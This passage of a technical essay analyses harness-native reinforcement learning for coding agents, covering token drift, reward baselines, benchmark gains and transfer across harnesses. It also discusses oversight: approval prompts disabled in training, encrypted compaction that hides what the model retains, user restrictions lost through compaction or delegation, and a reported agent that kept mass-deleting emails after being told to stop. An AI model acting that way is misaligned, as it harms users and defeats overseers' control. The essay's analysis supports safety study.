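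By rebuilding the context, the harness can also split one attempt into several training sequences. When it starts a sub-agent or summarises a long history, the next context no longer begins with the previous one, so the trainer has to start a new sequence. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sequence, and the average attempt produced 2.4.

### Why a transcript is not enough

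The proxy has to store tokens because the harness works with text, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In an example from He and colleagues, the model may generate the word "having" as "h" followed by "aving". The server converts these tokens to text for the harness, which includes the text in its next request. The server then splits the text into tokens again, this time perhaps as "hav" and "ing", and the difference isn't visible in a transcript.

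Engineers call this mismatch token drift, and it has other causes. The template that lays out a conversation may drop a marker from an earlier turn or insert a line break. The server may also repair a malformed tool call before passing it on, so the harness returns something the model never wrote. Drift is more likely in long attempts. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that it affects about 40% of samples for tasks of about 200 turns.

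Drift harms training because each update changes the probabilities of specific tokens in specific contexts. If the trainer rebuilds an attempt from its text, it may adjust the probability of "hav" where the model had produced "h", and it may evaluate every later token in a context the model did not have. KwaiKAT avoids the problem by sending token numbers directly to the model server instead of using the text interface. LEGO-RL and Polar record the original tokens as the model generates them.

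He and colleagues warn against repairing the mismatch by pasting the original tokens back into the next context, as some training systems do to keep the whole attempt in one sequence. The model read the re-split version when it chose its next action, so the trainer would be evaluating that action in the wrong context. Agent Lightning instead starts a new sequence wherever the tokens fail to match, which means repeating some computation.

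Much of an attempt is text that the model did not write, including instructions, file contents and test results. The trainer keeps this text as context but uses a mask to give it no weight in the update. The mask is a list with a 1 for each token the model generated and a 0 for every other token. In the page-count example, each token in the command `pytest -q; cat pages.py` would get a 1, and each token in the output `assert 2 == 3` would get a 0. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to predict the output of failing tests and the harness's own instructions, neither of which it generates.

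Even the model's own output can be misattributed, because a commercial harness also calls the model for housekeeping, such as summarising a session or updating stored notes. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a passive log mixes these calls with the agent's decisions. The paper's harness, a commercial coding agent called KCoder, has a training mode that switches off the background calls, and an automatic test checks that a simple exchange with one tool call produces exactly two requests. LEGO-RL separates out calls by sub-agents and does not train on them.

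Even with the correct tokens, the training program can still assign them different probabilities than the model did when it generated them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Small numerical differences can lead the training program to choose different experts from those used during generation. LEGO-RL records the original choices and repeats them in training, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from 0.9946 to 0.9993. In an early version that repeated the choices one token out of step, the correlation fell to 0.75, although the system appeared to be running normally.

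### From eight attempts to one update

A reward of 1 says little by itself, since on an easy task nearly every attempt earns it. LEGO-RL therefore has the model try each task eight times and scores each attempt against the group. For an attempt with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, the group-relative advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, std is the standard deviation and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero.

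Suppose six of the eight attempts pass. The average is 0.75, and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and each failure gets $(0-0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. In general, if a share $p$ of the attempts pass, a success gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer result always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value, so a single success among eight would get +2.65.

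The trainer then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. While the weights are still those that produced the attempts, LEGO-RL's update follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k}\mid c_{i,k}).$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token the model wrote in attempt $i$, $c_{i,k}$ is everything in the context before that token, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in that attempt. The full method, GSPO, also limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities.

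Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If an agent needlessly deletes a file on the way to a correct fix, the deletion gets the same upward push as the fix. Comparing attempts within the group corrects part of this. A habit equally common in all eight attempts gets six pushes of +0.58 and two of −1.73, which cancel. But behavior that is more common in attempts that pass the tests still gets a net upward push, whether it helped, did harm the tests don't measure, or had no effect.

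The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, describes a partial remedy. When a tool call causes an error, Poolside applies a penalty of 0.05 only to the tokens of that step. An attempt also loses 0.1 if it contains a malformed tool call or quits before making a minimum number of calls. Positive reward still comes only from the verifier at the end.

If all eight attempts pass, the average is 1, so every $r_i - \bar r$ is 0 and so is every advantage. The same happens if all eight fail, with an average of 0. In both cases the attempts don't differ in reward, so the gradient is zero and the task has no effect on the weights, even though the agent may have worked for two hours across the eight attempts.

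Such groups are common. Du and colleagues had another Qwen model try each candidate task four times. It never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. They kept the rest, about one in seven, which it had solved one to three times. Training on these tasks raised the score on a separate benchmark, while training on an equally large random sample left it unchanged. Selection becomes less effective as the model improves. In the OpenHands run, the share of groups with eight equal results rose from 44.7% in the first pass to 51.4% in the last, mainly because the model had learned to solve more tasks on all eight attempts.

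Poolside likewise drops tasks that its starting model always or never solved, and samples the harder remaining tasks more often. He et al. put back about 1,000 tasks that their model had failed in all four trial attempts, so that the set wouldn't be too easy. Each of these tasks contributes nothing to training until the model first solves it, but that success then has a large advantage.

### Disputes over the baseline

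Developers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation when comparing attempts. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does not. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that division exaggerates trivial differences when every attempt is equally correct. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but one loses a hundredth of a point for style. The standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure among the eight. The problem can't arise when the reward is only 0 or 1, as in LEGO-RL. It appears once developers add small rewards for style or manners, which is also where they would add small rewards for careful behaviour.

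Poolside compares each attempt with the length-weighted average of the others. If the attempts are equally long and six of eight pass, a success gets $1 - 5/7 \approx +0.29$ and a failure gets $0 - 6/7 \approx -0.86$. Without the division, Cursor's figures would be +0.25 and −0.75. In all these versions, a failure counts three times as much as a success, but the choice of version affects how much one task's group counts relative to another's.

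When a harness splits an attempt into several sequences, the baseline depends on whether rewards are averaged over attempts or over sequences. He and colleagues give the example of a successful attempt that yields three sequences and a failed one that yields a single sequence. The baseline is 1/2 averaged over attempts but 3/4 averaged over sequences, so the second method penalizes the failure more just because the harness split the other attempt. They argue for averaging over attempts, but in their test this change alone lowered the best validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%. The score rose to 38.2% only when they also gave each attempt equal weight in the update, regardless of how many sequences it had produced.

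KwaiKAT avoids group comparison, partly for this reason. It trains a second model, a critic, to predict the eventual reward from each point in an attempt, and measures actions against that prediction. During training the critic can read the test results and later turns, which the agent cannot see. KwaiKAT discards the critic before deployment.

### What the training changed

All three research groups report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests.

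| Study | Model | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | mini-SWE-agent | 41.8% | 56.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
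| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The LEGO-RL gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is based on the highest score the run reached. Du and colleagues tested the OpenHands model 26 times during its run, and its last score was 68.6%. With 500 problems, a single test has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the best of 26 will tend to overstate the model's real level. Each harness also had only one run. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. This is a greater problem for comparing different models than for comparing one model before and after training, and LEGO-RL's training tasks came from other repositories.

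In the Polar results, much of the small model's gain in Codex probably came from learning to operate the harness rather than from getting better at repairing software. The same model, trained on the same 293 tasks, improved by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, or three problems out of 500. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to tool formats and ways of submitting changes that were unfamiliar to the model. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in Pi before training.

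LEGO-RL's logs also show how the agent's behavior changed, mostly in the OpenHands run. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% at the start to 98.1% by the end. The number of files it looked at before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9, and the average attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. The verifier rewarded only passing tests, not rereading itself. Checking became more frequent as the score rose, though the logs cannot prove that the checking caused the improvement.

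Other habits improved less or got worse. Of the attempts in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. On the benchmark, edits to the wrong file fell from 6.4% of attempts to 3.0%, but attempts that used up their budget repeating the same steps rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Du and colleagues inferred this last category from repetition in the logs and consider it less reliable than the others.

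If the reward ignores effort, an agent can take more turns without penalty. Cursor instead subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with tokens, tool calls and turns, and rises most steeply for short tasks. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 for both success and efficiency, so that the model takes a more direct path. The extra checking in LEGO-RL may therefore not be typical of commercial agents. With a penalty on each turn, an agent would keep doing extra checks only where they raised the pass rate enough to outweigh the penalty.

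Du and colleagues evaluated solve rates, reward integrity, recording fidelity, monitoring tools and speed. Their results show that the training changes behaviour substantially. They did not test whether the trained agents carry out harmful requests, so the results give no estimate of the size or sign of the training term in the earlier identity, $A(\theta',h)-A(\theta,h)$.

### Harness-native training in commercial products

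Companies already train products this way. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It first continued the model's general training on code, then applied reinforcement learning in the Cursor harness, where a duplicate of the production servers supplied the tools. The score on Cursor's internal benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, but Cursor's report does not show how much each stage contributed. During the run, the model sometimes began writing long reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to counter them when it sees fit.

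Poolside trained its Laguna models in the harness it ships, with the same tools, conversation template and control code. Poolside points out that an engineer who edits the product's harness also changes the model's training conditions.

OpenAI has disclosed less. In the statement that Willison quotes, Gabriel Chua lists "iterative verification" among the things Codex models learn while training with their harness, which resembles the checking that increased in LEGO-RL. OpenAI's July account adds that one harness now serves both Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for general office tasks. This harness only appends to the history, which saves computation and would also keep more of each attempt in a single training sequence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its next flagship, presents changes to the Codex harness alongside the model, including a new way to keep notes when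 the context window fills. It describes these changes as product features and does not explain their role in training.

A harness that developers call unmodified can still behave differently in training. For training, Cursor removes some tools and makes others stricter about their arguments to encourage precision. KCoder's training mode turns off stored memory and ends an attempt with an error when the context overflows, whereas the product would write a summary and continue.

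The difference most clearly relevant to safety is in how permissions are handled. Li and colleagues train KCoder in its most permissive mode, in which "approval prompts do not exist", and rely on sandbox isolation and time limits to prevent harm. This is sensible inside a disposable machine, and no staff could answer prompts for tens of thousands of attempts. But it means that $T_H$ differs between training and use at the step where a person can refuse a request. In training, a risky command runs without approval, and if the tests pass, its tokens become more probable. Because no request is ever denied, the agent doesn't practise accepting a refusal and finding a permitted way to continue during this stage of training. Developers could add simulated refusals to the training harness and reward the agent for respecting them, but Li and colleagues' training set-up does not include this step.

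## What carries over when the model is moved to another harness

A model trained through one harness may end up working in another. A customer may connect it to a different coding tool, or its developer may rewrite the original harness. As before, let $J(\theta,h)$ be the average score of weights $\theta$ in harness $h$. If training in $h$ changes the weights to $\theta'$, the gain that carries over to another harness $g$ is

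$$J(\theta',g)-J(\theta,g).$$

Both terms use $g$ because some harnesses are harder than others. Before training, the Qwen model that Du and colleagues used scored almost 7 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, so a lower score after a move from OpenHands to OpenCode would prove little by itself.

### Learning the interface along with the task

A training update makes all the model's tokens in a successful attempt more probable. In the page-count example, those tokens include the expression `(items + size - 1) // size`, which would fix the program in any harness. They also include the tool's name and the layout of its arguments, which may work only in this one. If every practice attempt runs in the same harness, the reward cannot separate the fix from the tool-call format. KwaiKAT calls the result overfitting to the harness and describes three forms of it.

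A model can become tied to one action format. KwaiKAT reports that more of the model's tool calls fail to parse when their format changes. When Du and colleagues diagnosed a run in which all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn, they found that the program that extracts tool calls from the model's text was incompatible with the model's output. The release notes for Lego-X's *qwen3_5_35b_a3b_cc_200k_rl*, the LEGO-RL model trained in Claude Code, warn that using any parser other than the one used in training will degrade the tool calls without an error message.

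A model can also depend on the layout of the history. KwaiKAT reports that the model's behaviour gets worse when a harness rearranges the context. Suppose the training harness always puts the newest test result last. The model may learn to treat the last result it reads as the current state of the program. If another harness then places a summary containing an old `1 passed` after a newer failure, the model may report success.

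The third form concerns control flow, meaning when the harness prompts the model to reflect and when it ends the run. KwaiKAT finds that a model used to such prompts fails to plan for itself without them. For example, if a harness answered every edit with an instruction to run the tests, a model trained there might never learn to run them unprompted. In the basic Codex loop, where a message without a tool call ends the run, it would then announce an untested fix. Turn limits can have a similar effect. Lego-X reports that its model "learned to spend turns" under a limit of 200, and that a lower limit cuts off the second half of its attempts and loses most of the gain from training.

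### What happens after training in one harness

Models trained by imitation lose the most when moved to another harness. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, fine-tuned one model on recorded attempts from OpenHands and another on attempts from mini-swe-agent, a much lighter harness, then tested each model in both. According to the summary in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified when the test harness matched the training data, and 19.0% to 28.0% when it did not. Both models did much worse in the harness they weren't trained on, so the difficulty of one harness can't explain the gap.

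In *OPENFORGE RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used imitation and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of the OpenClaw harness, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table gives each version's success rates on the ClawEval benchmark, with the change from the model before this training in percentage points.

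| Test harness | Untrained model | Trained in ZeroClaw only | Trained in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 46.0% (+13.5) | 48.5% (+16.0) |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 14.7% (+3.3) | 20.9% (+9.5) |
| Codex | 12.2% | 16.8% (+4.6) | 32.5% (+20.3) |

Training in ZeroClaw alone also helped in two unfamiliar harnesses, but the gain was only about a quarter as large in OpenClaw and a third as large in Codex. Yu and colleagues conclude that training generalises across similar harnesses. The raw gains don't support this, because OpenClaw is more similar to ZeroClaw than Codex is but gained less. However, OpenClaw was also harder to learn. As a share of the gain from training in all three harnesses, the gain from ZeroClaw training was 35% in OpenClaw and 23% in Codex, which fits their conclusion. Two unfamiliar harnesses are too few to settle how much similarity matters.

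Du and colleagues compared another company's model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the base model from which KwaiKAT built it. In Claude Code, the harness in which KwaiKAT reports its results, KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than its base (66.8% against 63.4%). In OpenHands, it scored 0.4 points lower (67.0% against 67.4%). Du and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause, but they take the results as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another.

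The evidence for that reading is weaker than it first appears. KAT-Coder's largest gain, 4.2 points, came in OpenCode. KwaiKAT names Claude Code and OpenHands among its training harnesses but not OpenCode, although its list is not exhaustive. Familiarity with a harness therefore doesn't predict these three results well. The differences are also small for a test of 500 problems. A loss of 0.4 points equals two problems, and the difference between two independent scores at this level has a standard error of about 3 points.

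In LEGO-RL's release notes, Lego-X writes that its three models, trained one each in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, all do best in their own training harness. The notes give each model's score only in that harness, so they don't show how much the score would drop in another.

### Varying the harness during training

KwaiKAT addresses this by changing the harness from one attempt to the next, so that only habits useful in many harnesses keep earning reward. It varies the format of tool calls, how the harness keeps or shortens the history, and how much planning the harness prompts. Some attempts run in mini-swe-agent, whose simple loop gives a clean training signal. Others run in products such as Claude Code and Codex, which compress and rearrange the context. KwaiKAT also renames tools, rewrites prompts and changes output formats while keeping what the tools do. The verifier checks test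 results rather than the form of the agent's actions, so the same task works in every version.

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a harness made of five interchangeable parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the format of returned results, context management, and the workflow. Each part has three versions, which makes $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. They trained one model only in the base harness and another, with the same training budget, in 18 harnesses chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice.

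On ClawGym-Bench, a set of general tasks with files and tools, the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored almost the same in the base harness, 59.8% and 59.6%. In 18 combinations that neither was trained in, the version trained in one harness scored 48.1% and the version trained in 18 scored 58.6%. The untrained model scored 34.8% in those combinations, so training in one harness still gave a gain of 13.3 points, and training in 18 gave a gain of 23.8.

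The advantage of variety was smaller in Claude Code, which was not in the set of 243. The untrained model scored 37.6%, the single-harness model 46.0% and the multi-harness model 49.6%. Variety probably helped less there because Claude Code's parts were new to the multi-harness model, whereas it had already used parts of the new combinations separately. Training in one harness did not always help. On JobBench-Easy, a benchmark of professional work, a smaller model scored 6.8% in Claude Code before this training, 5.8% after training in one harness and 14.8% after training in 18.

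Training on more harnesses did not always work better. With the smaller model, Bai and colleagues found that the balanced set of 18 harnesses scored 52.8% on new combinations in ClawGym-Bench, while 18 picked at random scored 47.9%. Training on all 243 with the same budget also did worse than the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. KwaiKAT likewise argues that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways.

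Training a model in more than one harness can even reduce its performance in the original one. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's harness and tested it there. Adding Claude Code to the training lowered the model's average score from 49.0% to 46.7% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in software applications, but raised it from 22.5% to 23.3% on SWE-Gym's software repair tasks. Their own method uses other harnesses only when every attempt at a task fails in the original, where the model would normally learn nothing from the task. The model then tries the task in variants of the harness that fix particular weaknesses, and learns from any success. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement remains when the model returns to the original harness.

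### Four familiar harnesses and a fifth

Le and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled study of training in several harnesses. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful attempts from four coding harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, collected through the same four harnesses. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses and in a minimal ReAct harness left out of training.

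The study compares two ways of grouping rewards. Both use the group-relative advantage, but they form the groups differently. Suppose the model tries one task four times in harness A and succeeds every time, then tries it four times in harness B and fails every time. The rule called Within compares attempts only with others in the same harness. The average reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, so no attempt differs from its group's average and all eight advantages are 0. The other rule, Cross, puts all eight attempts in one group. The average and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, and the advantages are

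$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1 \quad\text{in A},\qquad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1 \quad\text{in B}.$$

Cross therefore gets a learning signal from attempts that provide none under Within. In the study's data, 55.1% of attempts had an advantage of zero under Within, and none did under Cross.

The drawback of the extra signal is that if A is simply the easier harness, Cross strengthens everything the model wrote there, including habits that suit only A's tools, and weakens sensible steps it took in B. Le and colleagues checked whether the advantages revealed the harness by training a classifier to guess it from the advantage alone. The classifier did 4.5 percentage points better than with shuffled labels when the advantages came from Cross, and no better when they came from Within.

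Neither rule improved the model much. Averaged over the four training harnesses, the Within model solved 0.48 percentage points more problems than the fine-tuned model it started from, and the Cross model solved 0.77 more. The 95% confidence interval for Cross runs from 0.03 to 1.52, and a correction for multiple comparisons widens it to include zero. In the unseen harness, with eight attempts at each problem, the changes were −0.03 for Within and +0.13 for Cross, neither distinguishable from zero. Neither rule clearly beat the other in that harness. Over three training runs with different random seeds, Cross scored an average of 0.16 points higher than Within, but it scored lower in one of the runs.

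The choice of harness affected the solve rate far more than the version of the model did. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. Averaged over the four harnesses, the six versions differed by at most 0.91 points. The harness also largely determined how the model worked. Le and colleagues measured how often the model searched, edited, tested and so on, and compared these frequencies using a distance that is zero when they are identical. The smallest distance between two harnesses was 59 times the largest change that Cross training produced within one harness.

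A second model, Seed-Coder-8B, solved 5.0% of problems in the minimal harness, slightly more than the untrained Qwen3-8B's 4.1%. In SWE-agent it solved only 0.6%, compared with 4.0% for Qwen3-8B. All 1,000 of its attempts in OpenHands and all 1,000 in Qwen Code ended in an error without changing the code.

The study's test in the unseen harness wasn't sensitive enough to show that reinforcement learning doesn't transfer. Even with eight attempts per problem, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.88 to 1.14 points, depending on the comparison. The whole 0.77-point gain could have carried over, and the test would probably have missed it.

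The study's conditions also left little gain to transfer. The model is small and solved at most about one problem in ten in any harness. It learned from replayed attempts, whereas the LEGO-RL models improved by about 6 to 9 points while generating new attempts throughout training. Le and colleagues refreshed the data once, halfway through a Cross run, without a detectable benefit. They didn't train a comparison model in a single harness, so their results can't show whether variety helped. The study's firmest result is that a small model's performance still depended heavily on the harness after modest training.

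### Whether safe behaviour carries over

All of these transfer studies measure task success. None measures whether a model that has learned caution in one harness stays cautious in another. With $A(\theta,h)$ again the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, and $\theta'$ now the weights after safety training in $h$, the question is how

$$A(\theta',g)-A(\theta,g)\quad\text{compares with}\quad A(\theta',h)-A(\theta,h).$$

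Testing whether the safety effects of training carry over to another harness requires measuring the model in both the training harness and a new one, before and after training. *HarnessSafe* found that GPT-5.6-Sol was safer in Codex than in Claude Code, but that comparison covers only the model after training. Gringras warns that safety may not transfer between ways of deploying a model, but the evidence for this comes from changing the harness while keeping the model's weights fixed.

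The closest experiments keep the harness's safety measures and change the model. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) used an automated search to build a harness that protects GPT-4o-mini against planted instructions, then put Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in it without further changes. The attack success rate fell from 32.1% to 0.9%, and the share of useful work completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 63.4%. *SafeEvolve* (2026) took safety instructions and skills developed with Qwen3.5-4B and gave them to other models. The instructions and skills helped, but the benefit depended on the model, and they sometimes reduced useful work.

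These results are encouraging for safeguards written as code or instructions, which a developer can copy from one agent to another, but each transfer needs testing on the new model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which builds harnesses for agents that repair security flaws, a harness made for one model raised a second model's success rate by 24.5 points and lowered a third's by 12.2. None of these experiments shows what happens to caution trained into the weights.

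The results on task success suggest two possibilities. A model might learn to recognise a harmful request by its content, and this ability could transfer much as general problem-solving skill seems to. Or it might learn to be careful only when it sees cues from its training harness, such as an approval prompt or a permissions notice in a familiar place. The second is plausible because Pan and colleagues found that the format of tool descriptions alone can make a model refuse less often.

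Training across varied harnesses might help caution transfer, but only if the reward depends on caution. Training on task success pushes a model to learn a new harness's tool calls, because it fails its tasks without them. But a model that stops asking before a risky command may pass just as many tests as before, in which case the same training doesn't push it to start asking again. Lego-X notes that its model's safety behaviour comes from the original Qwen model and was not a target of its reinforcement learning. That leaves open whether the training changed this behaviour anyway, in Claude Code or in any other harness.

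## How decisions pass between harness code and the weights

An agent's caution can come from either its harness or its model. So can its decisions about what to remember, how to plan, which work to hand to a sub-agent, when to check its results and when to stop. A programmer can write a rule for any of these decisions into the harness or leave the decision to the model, in which case training shapes how the model makes it. The table gives invented examples.

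| Decision | As a rule in harness code | As a choice left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What to keep from the history | Delete test output after ten rounds | Write a summary and choose what goes into it |
| How to plan | Demand a list of steps before the first edit | Plan only when the task seems to need it |
| What to delegate | Send each file to its own sub-agent | Choose what to hand over and what to explain |
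| When to check | Run the tests after every edit | Run the tests when an edit looks risky |
| When to stop | End the run after 100 calls | Write a final message |

In many harnesses, the code and the model each control part of a decision. Bolin shows that Codex gives the model a tool for recording a task plan, but the model chooses when to call it and what to write. Training can also turn a harness rule into a habit that nobody planned, as happened with the turn limit and Lego-X's model.

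An overseer can test a rule in the harness code separately and switch it off, but can study a habit in the model's weights only by running the agent many times. Even then, the overseer may miss rare violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs would get through 300 independent runs without a violation about 5% of the time.

### Compaction as a trained skill

Users of Codex originally started compaction by typing a command. The harness then sent the model the whole conversation with instructions to summarise it, and began the next context from the summary. The model chose what to keep, but it followed written instructions and produced ordinary text that anyone could check.

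By January 2026, according to Bolin, compaction ran automatically through a dedicated OpenAI service. The service returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user cannot read. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A harness could save the full history before compaction. An overseer could then see what had happened in the run, but not which parts of it the model had kept.

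OpenAI had meanwhile changed the model too. Earlier models could continue from a compacted record if a harness gave them one, but OpenAI made such runs part of training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls it the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and says it works coherently over millions of tokens in one task.

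The card does not explain the procedure, but the general mechanism is easy to state. Let $x_k$ be the new history in context window $k$, and $m_k$ the record that carries forward from it. If the model writes the record, then

$$m_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_{k-1}, x_k, \text{a request to compact}),$$

and window $k+1$ opens with $m_k$. The tokens of $m_k$ are outputs of the policy, so a trainer can give them the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. Records that lead to passing tests become more probable, and over many attempts the model learns what is worth keeping. Not every training harness offers this practice: KCoder's simply ends the attempt.

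### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a user writes, "Tidy up this project, but leave the archive folder alone." Several hours later the context fills up, and the compacted record reads, "Task: tidy up the project. Done: source, tests, documents. Left: archive, temporary files." The next context omits the restriction and lists the protected folder as unfinished work. The record could have been identical if the user had never mentioned the archive, so the model can't tell from it that the folder is off limits. It can recover the restriction only if the harness lets it look up the original message.

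Training on compaction could make such losses rarer or more common, depending on the reward. A verifier that runs tests rewards records that keep what the tests depend on, such as file names, recent failures and the next step. Unless the verifier also checks the archive folder, a record without the restriction earns the same reward. Because the record has to be short, there may even be some pressure to leave the restriction out. The risk of losing it also grows over a long run. If each compaction keeps a restriction with probability 0.98, and a lost restriction never returns, the chance that it survives 20 compactions is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

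OpenAI did train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to respect users in a related situation, when the user changes files during a run. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such changes. In reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them in place. A harness could have enforced something similar by locking any file the user had touched, but OpenAI put the rule into the weights. A user's edit is easier to respect than a restriction stated in conversation, because the edit stays in the files, where the model can find it after any number of compactions.

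Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, gives a second-hand account of a February 2026 incident in which an agent running in the OpenClaw harness began to mass-delete the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, despite an explicit instruction to stop. Lambert mentions compaction only as a general way instructions can disappear, so the account does not establish that compaction caused the deletion. Losing an early restriction could explain why an agent starts deleting emails. It is less able to explain why an agent continues after being told to stop, because that instruction would be among the newest items in the context if the harness had delivered it.

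Lambert's own assistant does not rely on the model to remember to ask for confirmation. Its harness holds back any tool call that could change data until the user confirms it, and treats every tool as able to change data unless it is explicitly marked read-only. This rule was never in the model's context, so compaction cannot remove it.

To measure the effect of lost restrictions directly, an evaluator could simply give agents a long task with a restriction at the start, run it once with room for the whole history and once with forced compaction, and compare how often they broke the restriction. Neither Bolin nor OpenAI's card reports such a test, so the size of the problem in Codex is unknown.

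### Handing work to a sub-agent

Delegation can lose a restriction in much the same way. A sub-agent usually sees only what the delegating model wrote for it and what the harness adds, not the rest of the conversation. In Gringras's map-reduce experiment, the workers almost never saw the answer options, which, like a user's restriction, limit what counts as an acceptable result.

Map-reduce splits every task because its code is written that way. Developers can instead train the model to decide whether to delegate, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the base for Composer 2. What the model learns again depends on the reward. If a sub-agent finishes its part and the tests pass, the hand-off earns full reward whether or not it mentioned the archive folder.

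If the harness splits work among sub-agents by a fixed rule, a reviewer can tell in advance what each sub-agent will read. When the model writes the hand-offs instead, the reviewer has to read them as the model produces them or have the harness attach the user's restrictions to each one.

### Advice moves into the weights, tools do not

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* tested which parts of a harness a model can do without after training. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software while two other models changed the harness around it. One wrote skills, which here means task-specific advice. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tools and hooks. A hook is code that adds a message at a certain moment, such as a warning when the agent repeats itself. At deployment, the researchers removed the skills and kept the tools and hooks.

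The effect of the skills depended on how much of the answer they revealed. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no skills, the model solved an average of 35.3% of problems across three benchmarks. Skills that nearly stated the answer, including function and variable names, raised success during training, but the model solved only 32.7% once they were removed. With skills that explained why a type of repair applied, without naming any code, it solved 38.3% after they were removed, even though the model trained without skills had twice as many practice attempts. The near-answers shortened practice attempts by about 41% and let the model skip the search for the faulty code, which it had to do unaided in the test.

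Advice can move into the weights because it works by changing what the model writes, and a model can learn to write the same thing unprompted. Practising without help probably made this easier. In the second pass through training, only 512 of the 1,058 tasks came with skills.

The tools and hooks behaved differently. The next table compares a model trained in the starting harness with one trained while the harness's tools and hooks evolved, averaged over the three benchmarks. Both models had the explanatory skills in training but not in the test.

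| Model | Tested in the starting harness | Tested with the evolved tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the starting harness | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained while tools and hooks evolved | 39.1% | 44.9% |

Without the evolved tools and hooks, the second model scored 5.7 points lower on average, and 7.7 points lower on one benchmark, even though its weights were unchanged. It was then less than a point better than the model that had never used them, so most of what it had learned from its special harness was how to use that harness.

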